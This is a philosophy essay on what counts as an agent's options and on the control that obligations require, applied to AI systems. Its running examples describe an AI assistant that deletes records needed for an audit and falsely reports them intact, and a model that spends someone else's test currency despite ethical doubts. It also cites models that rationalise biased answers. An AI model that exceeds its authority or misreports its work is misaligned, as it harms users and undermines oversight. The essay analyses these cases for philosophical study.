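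On another account, which Portmore calls tryism, an agent's options are the acts she would perform if she tried, intended or decided to perform them. This correctly implies that typing out a cure is not an option for Saru, because he would fail if he tried. But Albert, a genius, tries to answer one of the easiest problems on a maths test and gets it wrong because he overthinks it. Tryism implies that giving the correct answer was not an option for him, yet Albert himself would admit that he could and should have got it right. Portmore suggests that such mistakes are so frustrating because the person could have avoided them. Perhaps Albert would have succeeded if he had tried the obvious method first, but then the account needs to explain which ways of trying count.

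Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, restricts options to decisions. His subject is the subjective ought, which depends on what the agent believes. In his example, Jane comes to a raging creek while hiking. She is able to cross it, and crossing would be best, but she seriously doubts that she can. Hedden thinks it would be bizarre to call her irrational for turning back. He also imagines a twin with the same beliefs and desires who faces a creek she can't cross. It would be strange if the two women ought to do different things, since neither could tell which of them she was.

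Hedden concludes that something is an option for an agent only if she can do it, she believes she can, and anyone with the same beliefs and desires would have the same option. He argues that the decisions a person is able to make depend only on her state of mind, so deciding to cross a creek can meet all three conditions, while actually crossing it does not.

Two instances of one model can be real counterparts of Jane and her twin. Both may have received exactly the same text, while one is connected to a live database and the other to a sandbox. The same command then destroys records in the first case and nothing of value in the second. If a model makes decisions at all, Hedden's account gives both instances the same options, which seems fair when neither can tell where its commands will go.

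Koon (2020) argues in *Options Must Be External* that Hedden's conditions leave everybody without options. For any agent, there could be a duplicate in exactly the same mental state whom an unseen bus will kill a microsecond later. Even a decision takes some time, so the duplicate can't make one. She has no abilities, and hence no options. If people in the same mental state always have the same options, the original agent has none either, and neither does anyone else.

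Hedden replies to a related worry about demons who would interfere with a person's decisions, and suggests that the demands of rationality don't apply to their victims. Koon answers with the case of a man who could invest his savings wisely, buy lottery tickets, or jump into a woodchipper. A guardian angel would prevent him from deciding on the woodchipper but doesn't care about his money. If he buys lottery tickets, we can surely still criticise him, even though something outside his mind has removed one of his options. Koon's argument defeats the claim that options depend on the mind alone, but options could still include decisions.

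Koon proposes building options from the smallest movements an agent consciously controls. If a woman can't choose between moving her hand six micrometres and moving it seven, these aren't separate options for her.

Portmore reaches a similar limit in a different way. On his account, an act is an option if and only if the agent has control over whether she performs it. This includes the control we exercise by responding to reasons, as when we form a belief, as well as the control we have over what we do at will. He can choose which fist to hit a punching bag with and whether to hit it softly or hard, but he can't choose to hit it with exactly 100.0002 newtons of force. One of his punches might happen to have that force, but he could never have had an obligation to produce it.

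| Account | Saru's email | Albert's correct answer | A punch of exactly 100.0002 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some schedule of intentions | Option | Option | Not an option |
| Trying | Not an option | Not an option | Not an option |
| Decisions | Only decisions, such as to press T | Only decisions, such as to write a certain number | Only decisions, such as to punch softly |
| Control | Not an option | Option | Not an option |

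Writing the correct answer is an option for Albert under schedulism because he could have intended to write each symbol. The punch case shows that options can't be described in unlimited detail, but it doesn't help to choose between the accounts, since no intention or attempt would reliably produce that force. The control account gives the most natural result in all three cases, but Portmore defines control only roughly, and much depends on how one completes the definition.

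### A proof of 200 tokens

A language model produces text roughly as Saru would have to produce his email, one small piece at a time. Take a mathematical proof that is 200 tokens long, and suppose that the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.9 once all the tokens before it are correct. The probability of the whole proof is then about 7 in 10 billion:

0.9²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0000000007

If each correct token has a probability of 0.999 instead, the model writes the whole proof in about 82% of attempts:

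0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82

Neither 0.999 nor 0.9 settles what the model can do, so we can't conclude that proving the theorem is an option at the higher figure and not at the lower one.

The tiny figure is the probability of one exact wording, and there are many ways to write a proof. Suppose that at each step the model has a 90% chance of picking the token in the textbook's version, a 9.9% chance of picking a different token that keeps the proof sound, and a 0.1% chance of making an error that invalidates the proof. It will then reproduce the textbook's wording 7 times in 10 billion and write a valid proof 82% of the time. The model may be able to control whether the proof is valid without controlling its exact wording, just as a person can control whether they throw a punch without controlling its exact force.

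Even the exact wording may be easy to get. A token with a probability of 0.9 is always the most likely one, so if the operator turns off the randomness, the model will write the textbook's proof every time, even though nothing inside it has changed. A model with a success rate of 7 in 10 billion may therefore need only a different setting. Saru is much worse off, because no keyboard setting would help him.

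The high figure is no better as a test. A machine could hold 100 cards, 82 of them printed with the proof, and deal one at random. It would produce the proof as often as the better model does, but it couldn't prove theorems. A model that has memorised the proof may be more like this machine than like a mathematician. One way to check is to alter the theorem so that one step of the proof no longer works. If the model writes the same proof anyway, its success with the original is weak evidence of control. If it identifies the problem and takes another route, the evidence is much stronger, even if it makes more mistakes.

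If an agent could take a text one token at a time, as schedulism allows, almost any text would be an option, including the cure for cancer, as long as the software never ruled out the next token. An account based on trying instead needs a limit on how much luck it permits. Southwood discusses the philosopher David Estlund's definition, on which a person can do something if she would be "sufficiently likely" to do it were she to try and not give up. A chance of 82% is probably sufficient, and two independent attempts would raise it to about 97%, but there is no obvious threshold.

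*Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) holds that an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about. Schwarz notes that chance complicates this definition, since there may be no particular act that a given decision would produce. Chance enters a language model's output at every token, and whether the random pick is itself a kind of choosing is a separate question. On the control account, some of the failures could be like Albert's. If the model really responds to the reasons for each step, a valid proof may have been an option even in the 18% of attempts that went wrong.

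### Refusing

Duties to act, such as a duty to write a proof, can require skill that prohibitions on acting don't. In a case from Buckwalter and Turri's experiments, a lifeguard sees two people drowning too far apart for her to rescue both, and 93% of participants said that she had a duty to rescue both but was unable to. If ought implies can, they were wrong. But she can fulfil her duty not to drown either swimmer by doing nothing. An agent who always has the option of doing nothing can comply with every prohibition on acting at the same time, so inability never releases her from one.

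AI systems seem well able to refuse requests. A short text can decline any request, and many wordings would do, so the multiplication of many probabilities that makes an exact proof improbable hardly matters. In the database case, the assistant could have avoided both the deletion and the false report by stopping and asking the user what to do. But it may not have had the information to fulfill a duty to list every missing record. So if AI systems have obligations, the principle that ought implies can is less of a threat to prohibitions than to duties to help.

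Refusal may not always be an option. Saru's keyboard has all the keys he needs, but that isn't enough to make the cure an option for him. Likewise, a model could in principle produce a refusal, but a cleverly written prompt might make every refusal extremely improbable and leave the model insensitive to any reason for refusing. On the control account, refusing would then not be an option. An operator can also remove the option from outside, for example with a program that accepts only "approve" or "reject" and treats anything else as "approve". Stopping partway can also do harm: an assistant that has moved half of a hospital's appointments to a new calendar may do more damage by stopping than by finishing.

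A system that can refuse each harmful request may still be unable to refuse all of them. If it has a 99.9% chance of refusing each one, the chance that it refuses all of 1,000 independent requests is about 37%. Each failure may be like Albert's mistake, where the right response was available, but a perfect record is much harder to control. The developers are better placed to secure one, since they can add a second check that catches most failures.

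## What kind of control obligations require

If an agent's options are the things it controls, its obligations depend on what counts as control. Most people can touch their nose at will, but nobody can decide at will to believe that the fridge is full or to feel sorry about an unkind remark. Yet people tell each other to stop believing nonsense, and say that a man ought to be sorry for what he did. Philosophers who think we have obligations only about what we can do at will have to explain these statements away. Those who take the statements literally have to appeal to another kind of control, and an AI system might have one kind without the other.

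### Voluntary and rational control

According to Portmore, a person can perform a voluntary action just by deciding to, for any reason she finds sufficient, such as winning a bet, and can choose when to do it. He holds that she has voluntary control over whether she does something if and only if she can intentionally do it, and intentionally refrain, for any reason she takes to be sufficient. She also has indirect voluntary control over what she moves through voluntary actions, such as the car she is driving.

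Beliefs typically lack all three marks. Nobody can decide to believe that Aristotle swam on his thirtieth birthday because the belief would win them a bet, or put off believing it until Tuesday. Portmore (2014) notes in *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Choice* that he can choose to open the fridge and look inside, but when he sees a full jug of milk, he involuntarily forms the belief that he has plenty of milk.

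Rational control is the control we exercise by recognising reasons and responding to them. On Portmore's account, a person has it over whether she does something if and only if she has the capacity to respond appropriately to the relevant reasons, and whether she does the thing depends, in the right way, on whether and how she responds. Here "doing something" includes believing, wanting and intending. A woman who hears a reliable forecast of rain has rational control over her belief that it will rain, but she has none over her hunger. After eating a large meal too fast, she may know she has had enough and still feel hungry for about twenty minutes, until signals from her stomach reach her brain. She has rational control over her actions too, because they depend on her intentions. Portmore offers both definitions as approximations, and "in the right way" is left largely unspecified.

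### Guidance control

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea of guidance control as part of a theory of moral responsibility. *Precis of My Way* (Fischer 2010) introduces it with two cases in which Fischer drives a car. In the first, the car works properly, and he turns right but could have turned left. In the second, he turns right in exactly the same way, but the steering has a hidden fault that would make the car go right even if he tried to turn left. He never tries, so the fault doesn't affect what happens. In both cases he has guidance control of the car, which he would lack if a sneeze had made him jerk the wheel. Only in the first case does he also have regulative control, the power to make the car go another way.

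Fischer could still have tried to turn left in the second car. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt removed even that possibility by adding someone who stands ready to interfere with the agent's brain. Suppose a bookkeeper is thinking of falsifying her employer's accounts. Unknown to her, a surgeon has implanted a chip that will make her choose to falsify them if she shows any inclination to be honest. She shows none and falsifies the accounts because she wants the money, so the chip never does anything. She could not have done otherwise, but she seems as blameworthy as she would be without the chip.

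Some philosophers reply that she did have an alternative, since she could have shown the inclination that triggers the chip. Fischer calls such alternatives mere flickers of freedom. A flicker may be a complete accident from the agent's point of view, and he doubts that adding an accident could make someone responsible who otherwise wouldn't be.

On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, an agent has guidance control over an action when it comes from the agent's own, suitably reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" is the way the action came about, such as ordinary deliberation or direct stimulation of the brain. To test whether a mechanism responds to reasons, we keep it the same and imagine different reasons. The bookkeeper's mechanism was ordinary deliberation, so we leave the chip out and ask what she would have done if she had learned that auditors were coming the next day, or that the fraud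 would cost a colleague his job.

Responding to reasons has two parts. Receptivity is the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity is the ability to choose in accordance with them. Fischer and Ravizza set a higher standard for receptivity than for reactivity. The reasons an agent would recognise must include moral ones and form an intelligible pattern. A lift operator who sees one trapped passenger as a reason to stop the lift, but doesn't see two trapped passengers as a reason, fails this test. Reactivity requires only that the mechanism that produced the action would lead the agent to act otherwise in at least one case where there was sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza can therefore hold weak-willed people responsible, such as a gambler who knows he ought to go home but stays at the table.

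The philosopher Alfred Mele has objected that the standard is too low. He describes a man whose fear of leaving his house is so strong that he would miss his daughter's wedding next door, although he would go outside if the house were on fire. The man meets the standard, yet it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. Fischer and Ravizza could demand more reactivity, but then they would need to say how much.

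The mechanism must also be the agent's own. In *The Manchurian Candidate*, brainwashers secretly control a soldier's mind. Fischer denies that the soldier's practical reasoning is then his own, even if it responds to reasons. Ovenden explains in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* that, on this theory, an agent makes a mechanism his own by seeing himself as the agent of the behaviour that such mechanisms produce. A man who snaps at people when he is tired, and regards the snapping as his own doing, has taken responsibility for it in this sense.

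Guidance control fits obligation less well than it fits blame. With the chip in place, the bookkeeper would have falsified the accounts however she responded to reasons, so she could not have kept them honest. If ought implies can, she had no obligation to keep them honest, and it is hard to say what she did wrong. Perhaps people can deserve blame for acting from bad motives even when they have broken no obligation, or perhaps the principle is false in such cases. But anyone who accepts that ought implies can needs more than guidance control for obligation. Rational control as Portmore defines it adds what is missing by requiring that whether the agent acts depends on how she responds to reasons, and the bookkeeper lacked that control. Portmore is not committed to this requirement, and he says that if we have only guidance control over our attitudes, then rational control is a kind of guidance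 control.

### Obligations about beliefs and feelings

There is a short argument for limiting obligations to voluntary acts. If a person has an obligation to do something, she can do it. She can do only what is under her voluntary control. Beliefs, desires and intentions aren't under her voluntary control, so she can't be obligated to have them.

Portmore rejects the second step. For actions, "can" does imply voluntary control, but he thinks this follows from what actions are. Kicking a football is an action because the player's intention causes it, and the same movement of her foot is not an action when a doctor causes it by tapping her knee. We can't infer from this what "can" means for beliefs. The argument would also contradict many judgments that most people make, such as that parents ought to want what is best for their children and that it is wrong to hate people because of their race.

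Defenders of the voluntary view can reply that such failings result from earlier voluntary ones. A father who forgets his daughter's birthday didn't choose to forget it, but he may have chosen not to put it in his calendar. Portmore, in *Control, Attitudes, and Accountability*, answers with the case of Chen, an educated woman who grew up believing that the Earth is no more than a few thousand years old. She knows the scientific evidence against this and is capable of responding to it. But she has a weakness for conspiracy theories, and the only voluntary act that would make her give up the belief is reading a crank's book that claims the CIA wrote the Bible. She ought not to read it, because it is full of dangerous misinformation and she has promised her mother to avoid such books. So no voluntary act that would have changed her mind is one she ought to have performed, yet it still seems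 that she ought to have changed it.

The example is contrived, because a real person in Chen's position could voluntarily go through the evidence again. A second version is harder for the voluntary view to answer. In it, Chen could have changed her mind by surrounding herself with clear-thinking friends. The view then implies that her real failing was her choice of friends, but her failing seems to be that she disregarded the evidence. Looking for an earlier failing makes more sense for a drunk driver who brakes too late. By then she could not respond to the reasons for braking, so we look back to a time when she could, such as when she started drinking without arranging a lift home.

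Someone could still say that "Chen ought to change her mind" is only an evaluative ought, like the ought in "the clock ought to chime". Whether an evaluative ought is enough depends on whether she is accountable for her belief. In Portmore's view, a person is accountable for a failing if guilt about it would be appropriate, and guilt involves the thought that she deserves to feel bad. A woman with Tourette's syndrome may feel bad about shouting an obscenity, but guilt would be inappropriate if she had no control over it. Embarrassment seems more fitting than guilt for Chen's mistake about geology. The argument is more persuasive about a man who despises his neighbours because of their race, since he has something to feel guilty about even if he never shows it and has always treated them well.

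Pamela Hieronymi and Angela Smith have reached similar views by different routes. On Hieronymi's account of "evaluative control", a person believes something by settling for herself whether it is true, and she changes the belief by changing her answer. This differs from managing one's own mind from outside, as when somebody avoids the news to stay cheerful. Smith starts from what attitudes reveal. If a man forgets a close friend's birthday, his forgetting may reflect how little the friendship matters to him, so the friend can fairly ask him to justify himself. It would make no sense to ask him to justify a headache. Both philosophers write mainly about responsibility, and the claim that people have obligations about everything they control in this way is a further step. One can ask a chess player to justify a move without thinking that she was obliged to make a different one.

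Rational control also allows for obligations to perform acts that are only partly voluntary. A sincere apology requires contrition as well as words, and nobody can feel contrite at will. On the voluntary view, a man who has insulted his sister may be obligated to say that he is sorry, but he can't be obligated to apologise sincerely. On Portmore's view, he can be obligated to apologise sincerely, provided that he is capable of seeing what was wrong with the insult and feeling sorry for that reason.

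Voluntary control may also not be enough for obligation. A two-year-old can throw a cup at will, but Portmore thinks that if she cannot recognise the moral reasons against it, she bears little or no responsibility for ignoring them. A defender of the voluntary view could also require moral understanding, and the two sides would then agree about most actions and disagree mainly about attitudes.

The disagreement about attitudes can still affect which actions are right. In a case from Portmore's *Acts, Attitudes, and Rational Control*, Dr Singh can cure a patient by injecting him with drugs A and B. Either drug alone will kill him, and giving him neither will leave him in pain for life. She is about to form the intention to kill him by giving him only A. If we treat this intention as a fixed fact, she ought not to give him A. But she can respond to the reasons for curing him, so the intention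 is as much up to her as the injections are. Portmore concludes that she ought to give him A, along with B. This seems right, since otherwise people could get rid of their obligations by being about to form bad intentions.

### Kahn's objection

In a review of Portmore's book *Opting for the Best*, Kahn objects that the account postpones the question of what a person's options are without answering it. Portmore says they are the things over which she has rational control. In Kahn's summary, she has such control only if she can exercise her rational capacities appropriately. But whether she can do that seems to depend on whether doing it is one of her options.

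Kahn illustrates the theory with Pat, who forgets the deadline for a book review. Portmore would say that Pat had the capacity to respond to her reasons for believing that she had a deadline, but failed to use it well. On this view, meeting the deadline was therefore an option for her, and she is responsible for missing it unless she has an excuse. Kahn would ask whether using the capacity well was an option for her that week.

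The objection would succeed if we could explain Pat's capacity only by listing her options, but Fischer's way of testing a mechanism suggests an alternative. We can hold fixed how Pat keeps track of deadlines and see what happens in other cases. If she meets most deadlines, notices reminders and adjusts when an editor moves a date, she has the capacity, and we can tell this without assuming anything about her options. A man with severe amnesia would fail the same test.

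Part of the objection still stands, because Pat's obligation was to meet this deadline, and her record shows only that she is good with deadlines in general. Perhaps she forgets every time if we hold fixed everything about that week, including what was on her mind, but she usually remembers if we hold fixed only her memory and habits. Portmore's account is incomplete until he says which comparison matters, though it isn't circular. The same problem will arise for AI systems, where engineers can run the comparison by giving a model the same text a thousand times, or the same text with one fact changed.

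### Why braking is controlled and a reflex is not

When a child runs into the road, a good driver brakes before she has thought about it. She is still responding to reasons, since she would not have braked for a paper bag and would have braked less hard with a lorry close behind her. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, give similar examples: dodging a frisbee, watching for obstacles on a familiar drive while thinking about something else, and jumping into the water without thinking to save a drowning child. The National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) likewise describes nonconscious control in cognitive, motor and social skills.

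The driver's knee reflex is subpersonal, meaning that it belongs to a part of her and not to her as a whole. When a doctor taps her knee, her leg kicks even if a cup of hot tea is in the way. Subpersonal processes can be very sensitive. Her pancreas, for instance, adjusts its insulin output to her blood sugar, but does so whether or not she has any reason to want more insulin. Her braking, by contrast, draws on what she sees, what she knows about roads and her concern for the child, and she could explain afterwards why it was right.

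Every action depends on subpersonal processes. A driver can't brake, for example, unless nerves fire. Finding such processes inside an agent therefore doesn't show that the agent lacks control. Likewise, the multiplications inside a language model are subpersonal if the model is an agent at all, but finding them doesn't show whether the whole system controls what it produces.

Some philosophers use a stricter standard. *Implicit bias and moral responsibility* describes "personal-level control", which is deliberate and deliberative. Suppose an interviewer marks down a candidate because of a bias she doesn't know she has, then gives reasons that sound good. She lacks personal-level control over the fact that her decision is biased. That is plausible, but requiring such control for everything we do would be too strict, because a driver who daydreams through a red light hasn't deliberated either,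 and she still had a duty to stop.

### Applying the three kinds to AI systems

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, takes an AI system to control any action that results from the correct operation of its program. He assumes that the control condition holds so that he can formally define responsibility for outcomes. This would be far too broad as an account of the control that obligations require, because a washing machine controls its spin cycle in the same sense.

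Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller use a more demanding standard and still conclude that control is no barrier in principle. They understand control as responsiveness to reasons, which requires a system to detect the morally relevant features of a situation and respond appropriately. If someone is drowning, an appropriate response might be to call for help, which machines can do. Detecting that someone needs help requires only an internal state that correlates with the situation. People have no special detector for this. They notice that someone is shouting and waving their arms, and a machine can notice that too.

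Another objection is that an AI system's designers are the real source of what it does. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that sceptics raise the same objection about humans, whose choices also have outside causes. They think modest flexibility is enough, and that some systems have it because designers haven't fully determined the systems' decisions. Whether training leaves room for such flexibility is a separate question.

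The argument refutes the idea that machines lack some special organ for moral perception, but it doesn't show how much responsiveness is enough. A smoke alarm has an internal state that correlates with danger, and it responds by waking people up, but it responds the same way to burnt toast. Fischer and Ravizza's requirement of an intelligible pattern is much harder to meet. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller accept that detecting the same features as we do may not amount to being aware of reasons, which they discuss as a separate condition. They also leave open whether any current or future system meets all the conditions.

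Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, finds that limited control over actions is an obstacle to holding an AI system responsible. She draws on the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who set three conditions for holding an agent responsible: it must face a morally significant choice, have the understanding and evidence to judge the options, and have the control needed to choose between them. A system can write that one action is better than another without being able to perform either. For example, a chatbot may say that a hospital ought to treat the sickest patient first but have no power over the waiting list. Dai allows that a language model controls the text it generates. But then it could be responsible only for particular pieces of text, and not for wider patterns of harm that emerge from many of them.

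A model with tools can act on a judgment by writing a tool call, so this obstacle is smaller for the database assistant than for a chatbot. But a system can also be able to act on its moral judgments and still not do so. The reasoning trace of OpenAI's model included the question of whether spending somebody else's test currency was ethical, and the model then spent it. If the trace reflects what moved the model, the model was receptive to a moral reason but did not react to it. The gambler's case shows that one such failure is compatible with control. But if a system's moral judgments never affected its tool calls, it would lack the responsiveness to moral reasons that guidance control requires. Rational control also requires this responsiveness wherever moral reasons are the relevant ones.

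Voluntary control raises different problems. A chat model will write the word "apple" for almost any purpose a user mentions, such as winning a bet or settling an argument. But it can't choose when to write the word, because it runs only when other software calls it. More importantly, voluntary control requires the model to have intentions, and to have reasons that the model itself considers sufficient.

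An agent that keeps notes may even be able to produce something like a belief at will. Suppose it writes "backup completed" in a file when there is no backup, and the next instance reads the note and acts on it. A person could do much the same by writing a false entry in her diary and waiting until she had forgotten the truth. In Hieronymi's terms, this is managing a belief from outside, which is different from settling the question of whether there is a backup.

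Whether AI systems have beliefs is disputed. In *Toward an Ethics of AI Belief*, Ma and Valton (2023) identify beliefs by their role. Roughly, a system believes something if it is disposed to reason and act as though it were true. They add that little would change if we spoke of "belief-like states" instead. They suggest that AI systems might be morally obligated to hold certain beliefs, and that some of these systems' beliefs might wrong people. One of their examples is COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts whether offenders will reoffend. It gave a risk score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a Black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man whose record included two armed robberies and an attempted one. Ma and Valton disagree with each other about whether the score would have wronged Borden even if nobody had known about it or acted on it.

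COMPAS calculates its scores from information such as a family history of imprisonment and fights at school. If evidence that its scores are unfair can't lead it to change how it calculates them, it doesn't have rational control over them, and it has no obligation to score people fairly. Borden may still have been wronged when she was scored, but if so, the people who built or used the algorithm wronged her.

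### What the database assistant would need

The assistant would have voluntary control over deleting the closed accounts only if it could intentionally send or withhold the command for any reason it took to be sufficient. It isn't enough that a different instruction would have produced a different command, because a calculator's output also depends on its input.

For rational control, the assistant would need the capacity to respond to the reason that the audit provides, and the command would have to depend on how it responded. Reacting to the words "keep every closed account" would be weak evidence of this capacity. The evidence would be stronger if the assistant also kept the accounts when the user mentioned only that auditors were coming, and deleted them when the user explained that the law required deletion. An assistant with this capacity could still make a mistake, as Albert did on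 his maths test, and keeping the accounts would still have been an option. But if it responded only to the user's wishes, and never to the harm a deletion would do to others, it would be like the two-year-old. It might have rational control over whether it follows instructions, but not over whether it treats people decently.

The false report could have arisen in two ways. Suppose the database returned a message that it had deleted 4,000 closed accounts, but the assistant still believed, or had something like a belief, that they were all there. If it could respond to that evidence, then on Portmore's view it ought to have dropped the belief, whether or not it could do so at will. Telling it to be more honest would not address this mistake, which was about the database. If instead the assistant registered that the accounts were gone and wrote the opposite, the relevant control is over what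 it asserts, and the case is much closer to lying.

Guidance control would require the report to come from a reasons-responsive mechanism of the assistant's own. In Fischer and Ravizza's theory, the mechanism is the assistant's own only if the assistant sees itself as the agent of what the mechanism produces, which is a demanding condition for software. Suppose the assistant meets this condition, and the company has installed a filter that replaces any admission of lost data with a message that all is well. The assistant writes the false report itself, so the filter does nothing, like the fault in Fischer's second car. The assistant then has guidance control over the user's receiving a false report, even though the user would have received one anyway. If ought implies can, and the assistant had no other way to reach the user, it had no obligation to make sure the user received the truth.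 But it could have written a truthful report, so it may have had an obligation to do that. The company had an obligation not to install the filter.

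## Which outputs count as actions of the system

If the database assistant had an obligation to tell the user the truth, telling the user something must have been its own action. But agents also produce many things that aren't actions, as when people sneeze, blush or talk in their sleep.

The philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson held that a piece of behaviour is an action if it is intentional under some description. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light, and unknowingly alerts a prowler. Davidson counts this as one action with several descriptions. The man turned on the light intentionally and alerted the prowler unintentionally, but alerting the prowler was still something he did. If a friend had shoved him against the switch, his movement would not have been intentional under any description, so it would not have been an action.

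Anscombe asked "Why are you doing that?" to find the right description of an action. A man working a pump may answer that he is filling the tank. If someone asks why he is tapping out a rhythm with the handle, he may reply that he hadn't noticed, so he isn't tapping it out intentionally. McDowell (2011) points out that people can also act intentionally without planning to or forming an intention beforehand.

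### Six outputs and their descriptions

Suppose for now that the assistant has intentions and that it meant to tidy the database and tell the user how it went. The test then gives different results for different outputs.

A single token is normally only part of an action. A typist who writes "closed" hits the letter "s" intentionally, but if you asked her why, she would say she was writing "closed". A token can be a whole action when it is the entire output, such as "approve" in answer to a loan application. One token can also determine what action a longer text amounts to, as when the word "not" turns an order to delete the accounts into an order to keep them.

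The sentence "All closed accounts are still in place" could count as the action of telling the user that the accounts are safe. The words alone can't establish this, because the assistant might produce the same sentence while translating a letter or writing dialogue. On a traditional view, which the philosopher Iwan Williams describes in an interview (AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *Iwan Williams*), a speaker asserts something only if she intends to make the hearer believe it. Williams and Tim Bayne have proposed a less demanding account, which, according to a summary in an online profile (PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*), starts from how assertion develops in individuals and classifies chatbots as "proto-assertors".

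A step in the reasoning trace, such as the remark that inactive accounts look like clutter, is harder to classify. Working through a sum in one's head is an action, but many thoughts just occur to people. The remark would be an action if the assistant wrote it to work out what to delete, but it might have had a different purpose. *What's the plan?* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers biased models toward a wrong answer, and the models often wrote explanations that rationalised it. In those cases, the wrong answer must already have been influencing the model before it wrote the explanation. If that happened here, writing the remark might be an intentional act of defending a decision but not of making one.

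Declining a request is something people do, so a refusal can count as an action even though it can look like the absence of one. But an output is a refusal only if that description fits what happened. If the server crashes, the assistant hasn't refused anything. If the company's filter replaces the assistant's answer with an apology, the filter has blocked the answer, and the assistant hasn't refused. The description of what was refused also has to fit. If a model declines every message that contains the word "kill", including one from a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process, describing this as refusing to help with violence seems inaccurate.

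The tool call has the clearest purpose. If the assistant deleted every account with no activity since 2022 to clear out clutter, the deletion was intentional under that description, but perhaps not under the description "deleting the records the auditors need". The assistant still deleted those records, just as the man still alerted the prowler, so the deletion could violate an obligation even if the assistant never meant to delete anything it should have kept.

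The lost data is an effect, not an action, but people can describe an action by its effects. "The assistant destroyed 4,000 records" and "the assistant sent a command" may describe the same event. We can extend the description to later effects, such as a failed audit, a fine for the company, and an accountant losing her job. But by then other people have made their own decisions, so it is misleading to say that the assistant fired the accountant.

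It can be difficult to tell which effects an agent intended. Ward and his co-authors define an agent's intention by its reasons for its decision, and use this definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. We could apply this to the assistant by removing the possible reasons one at a time. If it doesn't send the command when someone has already archived the inactive accounts elsewhere, it was probably aiming to clear them out. If it still sends the command, it had a different aim or none.

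### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Everything so far has assumed that the assistant can intend something. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, denies that language models have the kind of agency this requires. His argument runs as follows:

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency. A responsible agent's actions express commitments that it can answer for.
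2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems, which include nearly all current language models, lack intrinsic intentionality and the capacity for self-attributed action, and so lack free will.
5. Therefore they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

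To support the first premise, Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's behaviour expresses a commitment.

"Intentionality" in the second premise means being about something. If a woman thinks there is a dog in the yard, her thought is about a dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C is about the temperature only because people read it that way. If the figure is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake. Keshet calls the woman's intentionality intrinsic and the thermometer's derived. Self-attributed action means taking what one does as one's own, as someone who makes a promise can later recognise that she has kept or broken it.

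The third premise explains free will in terms of acting for reasons and owning one's actions. It doesn't require that actions be undetermined.

Keshet gives several arguments for the fourth premise. Models learn relations between words without contact with the things the words refer to. They have no unified perspective from which to endorse or disown an output. The same prompt can lead to different outputs because the software samples from a probability distribution, but Keshet argues that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship".

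His conclusion is about praise, blame and accountability, and agents can violate obligations without deserving blame. But the fourth premise, if true, also affects the action test. A system whose states aren't about anything for the system itself has no intentions, so nothing it produces is intentional under any description.

### What shapes the probabilities

Keshet is right that a random pick, such as a roulette wheel landing on red, is not a choice. But this has little bearing on language models, because an operator can turn the randomness off. Keshet lists greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, among the standard methods. The model then gives the same answer every time, and he would presumably be no more willing to call it an agent.

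A wheel with 60 segments marked "keep the accounts" and 40 marked "delete them" gives the same odds in every situation. A model might instead delete the accounts in 40% of runs when nobody has mentioned an audit, 1% when auditors are coming, and 99% when the law requires deletion. The random pick works the same way in both cases, but the model's probabilities depend on the reasons for and against deletion. If the system makes anything like a choice, it does so in setting those probabilities, so showing that sampling isn't choosing doesn't show that the system makes no choice.

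Chance doesn't rule out authorship either. Davidson describes a man who presses hard with his pen to make ten carbon copies and isn't at all confident that he is succeeding. If all ten turn out legible, he has made them intentionally. Robert Kane allows chance into the decision itself. In his example, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault and is torn between helping and hurrying on. Kane argues that even if nothing determines which she does, either would be her own doing, because she has reasons for both and is trying to do both. Critics reply that the outcome then looks like luck. But a sceptic about AI agency who accepts that Kane's businesswoman acts can't deny that an AI system acts on the grounds of randomness alone.

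Keshet's argument depends on his claim that statistical correlations, not responsiveness to reasons, govern what models do. But both could play a role. Correlations in the training data may explain how a model came to produce certain outputs, while its responsiveness depends on how those outputs change when the reasons change. Inferring that a model is unresponsive to reasons because its outputs come from correlations resembles what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Keshet also points out that a model may assert that people ought to keep promises and later justify breaking them, without any capacity to reconcile the two. That inability would be good evidence against commitment, but it needs testing. An experimenter could show the model both statements and check whether its later answers change in a consistent way.

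Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn to predict the next token in existing text and that "sampling is not used during training". This is true of pretraining, where the model always predicts from the actual preceding text, a method known as teacher forcing. But in reinforcement learning, the model must first generate outputs, which are then rewarded. Barandiaran and Almendros describe the method used for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. The model generates several chains of reasoning, and each earns a reward according to how good it is compared with the others.

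Suppose that during reinforcement learning a model deletes required records in 40 of 100 attempts and scores badly each time, so the algorithm lowers the probability of deletion to 1%. The model now rarely deletes records because doing so led to low scores. This doesn't prove that the model has commitments, since natural selection also shaped the heart by its effects, and hearts have no intentions. But anyone who argues that models lack agency has to address this kind of training as well as next-token prediction.

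### Whether a model's states are about anything

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein challenge the claim that language models have no representations of their own. They argue that language models meet five conditions that philosophers have placed on mental representation, such as carrying information about the world and helping to cause behaviour.

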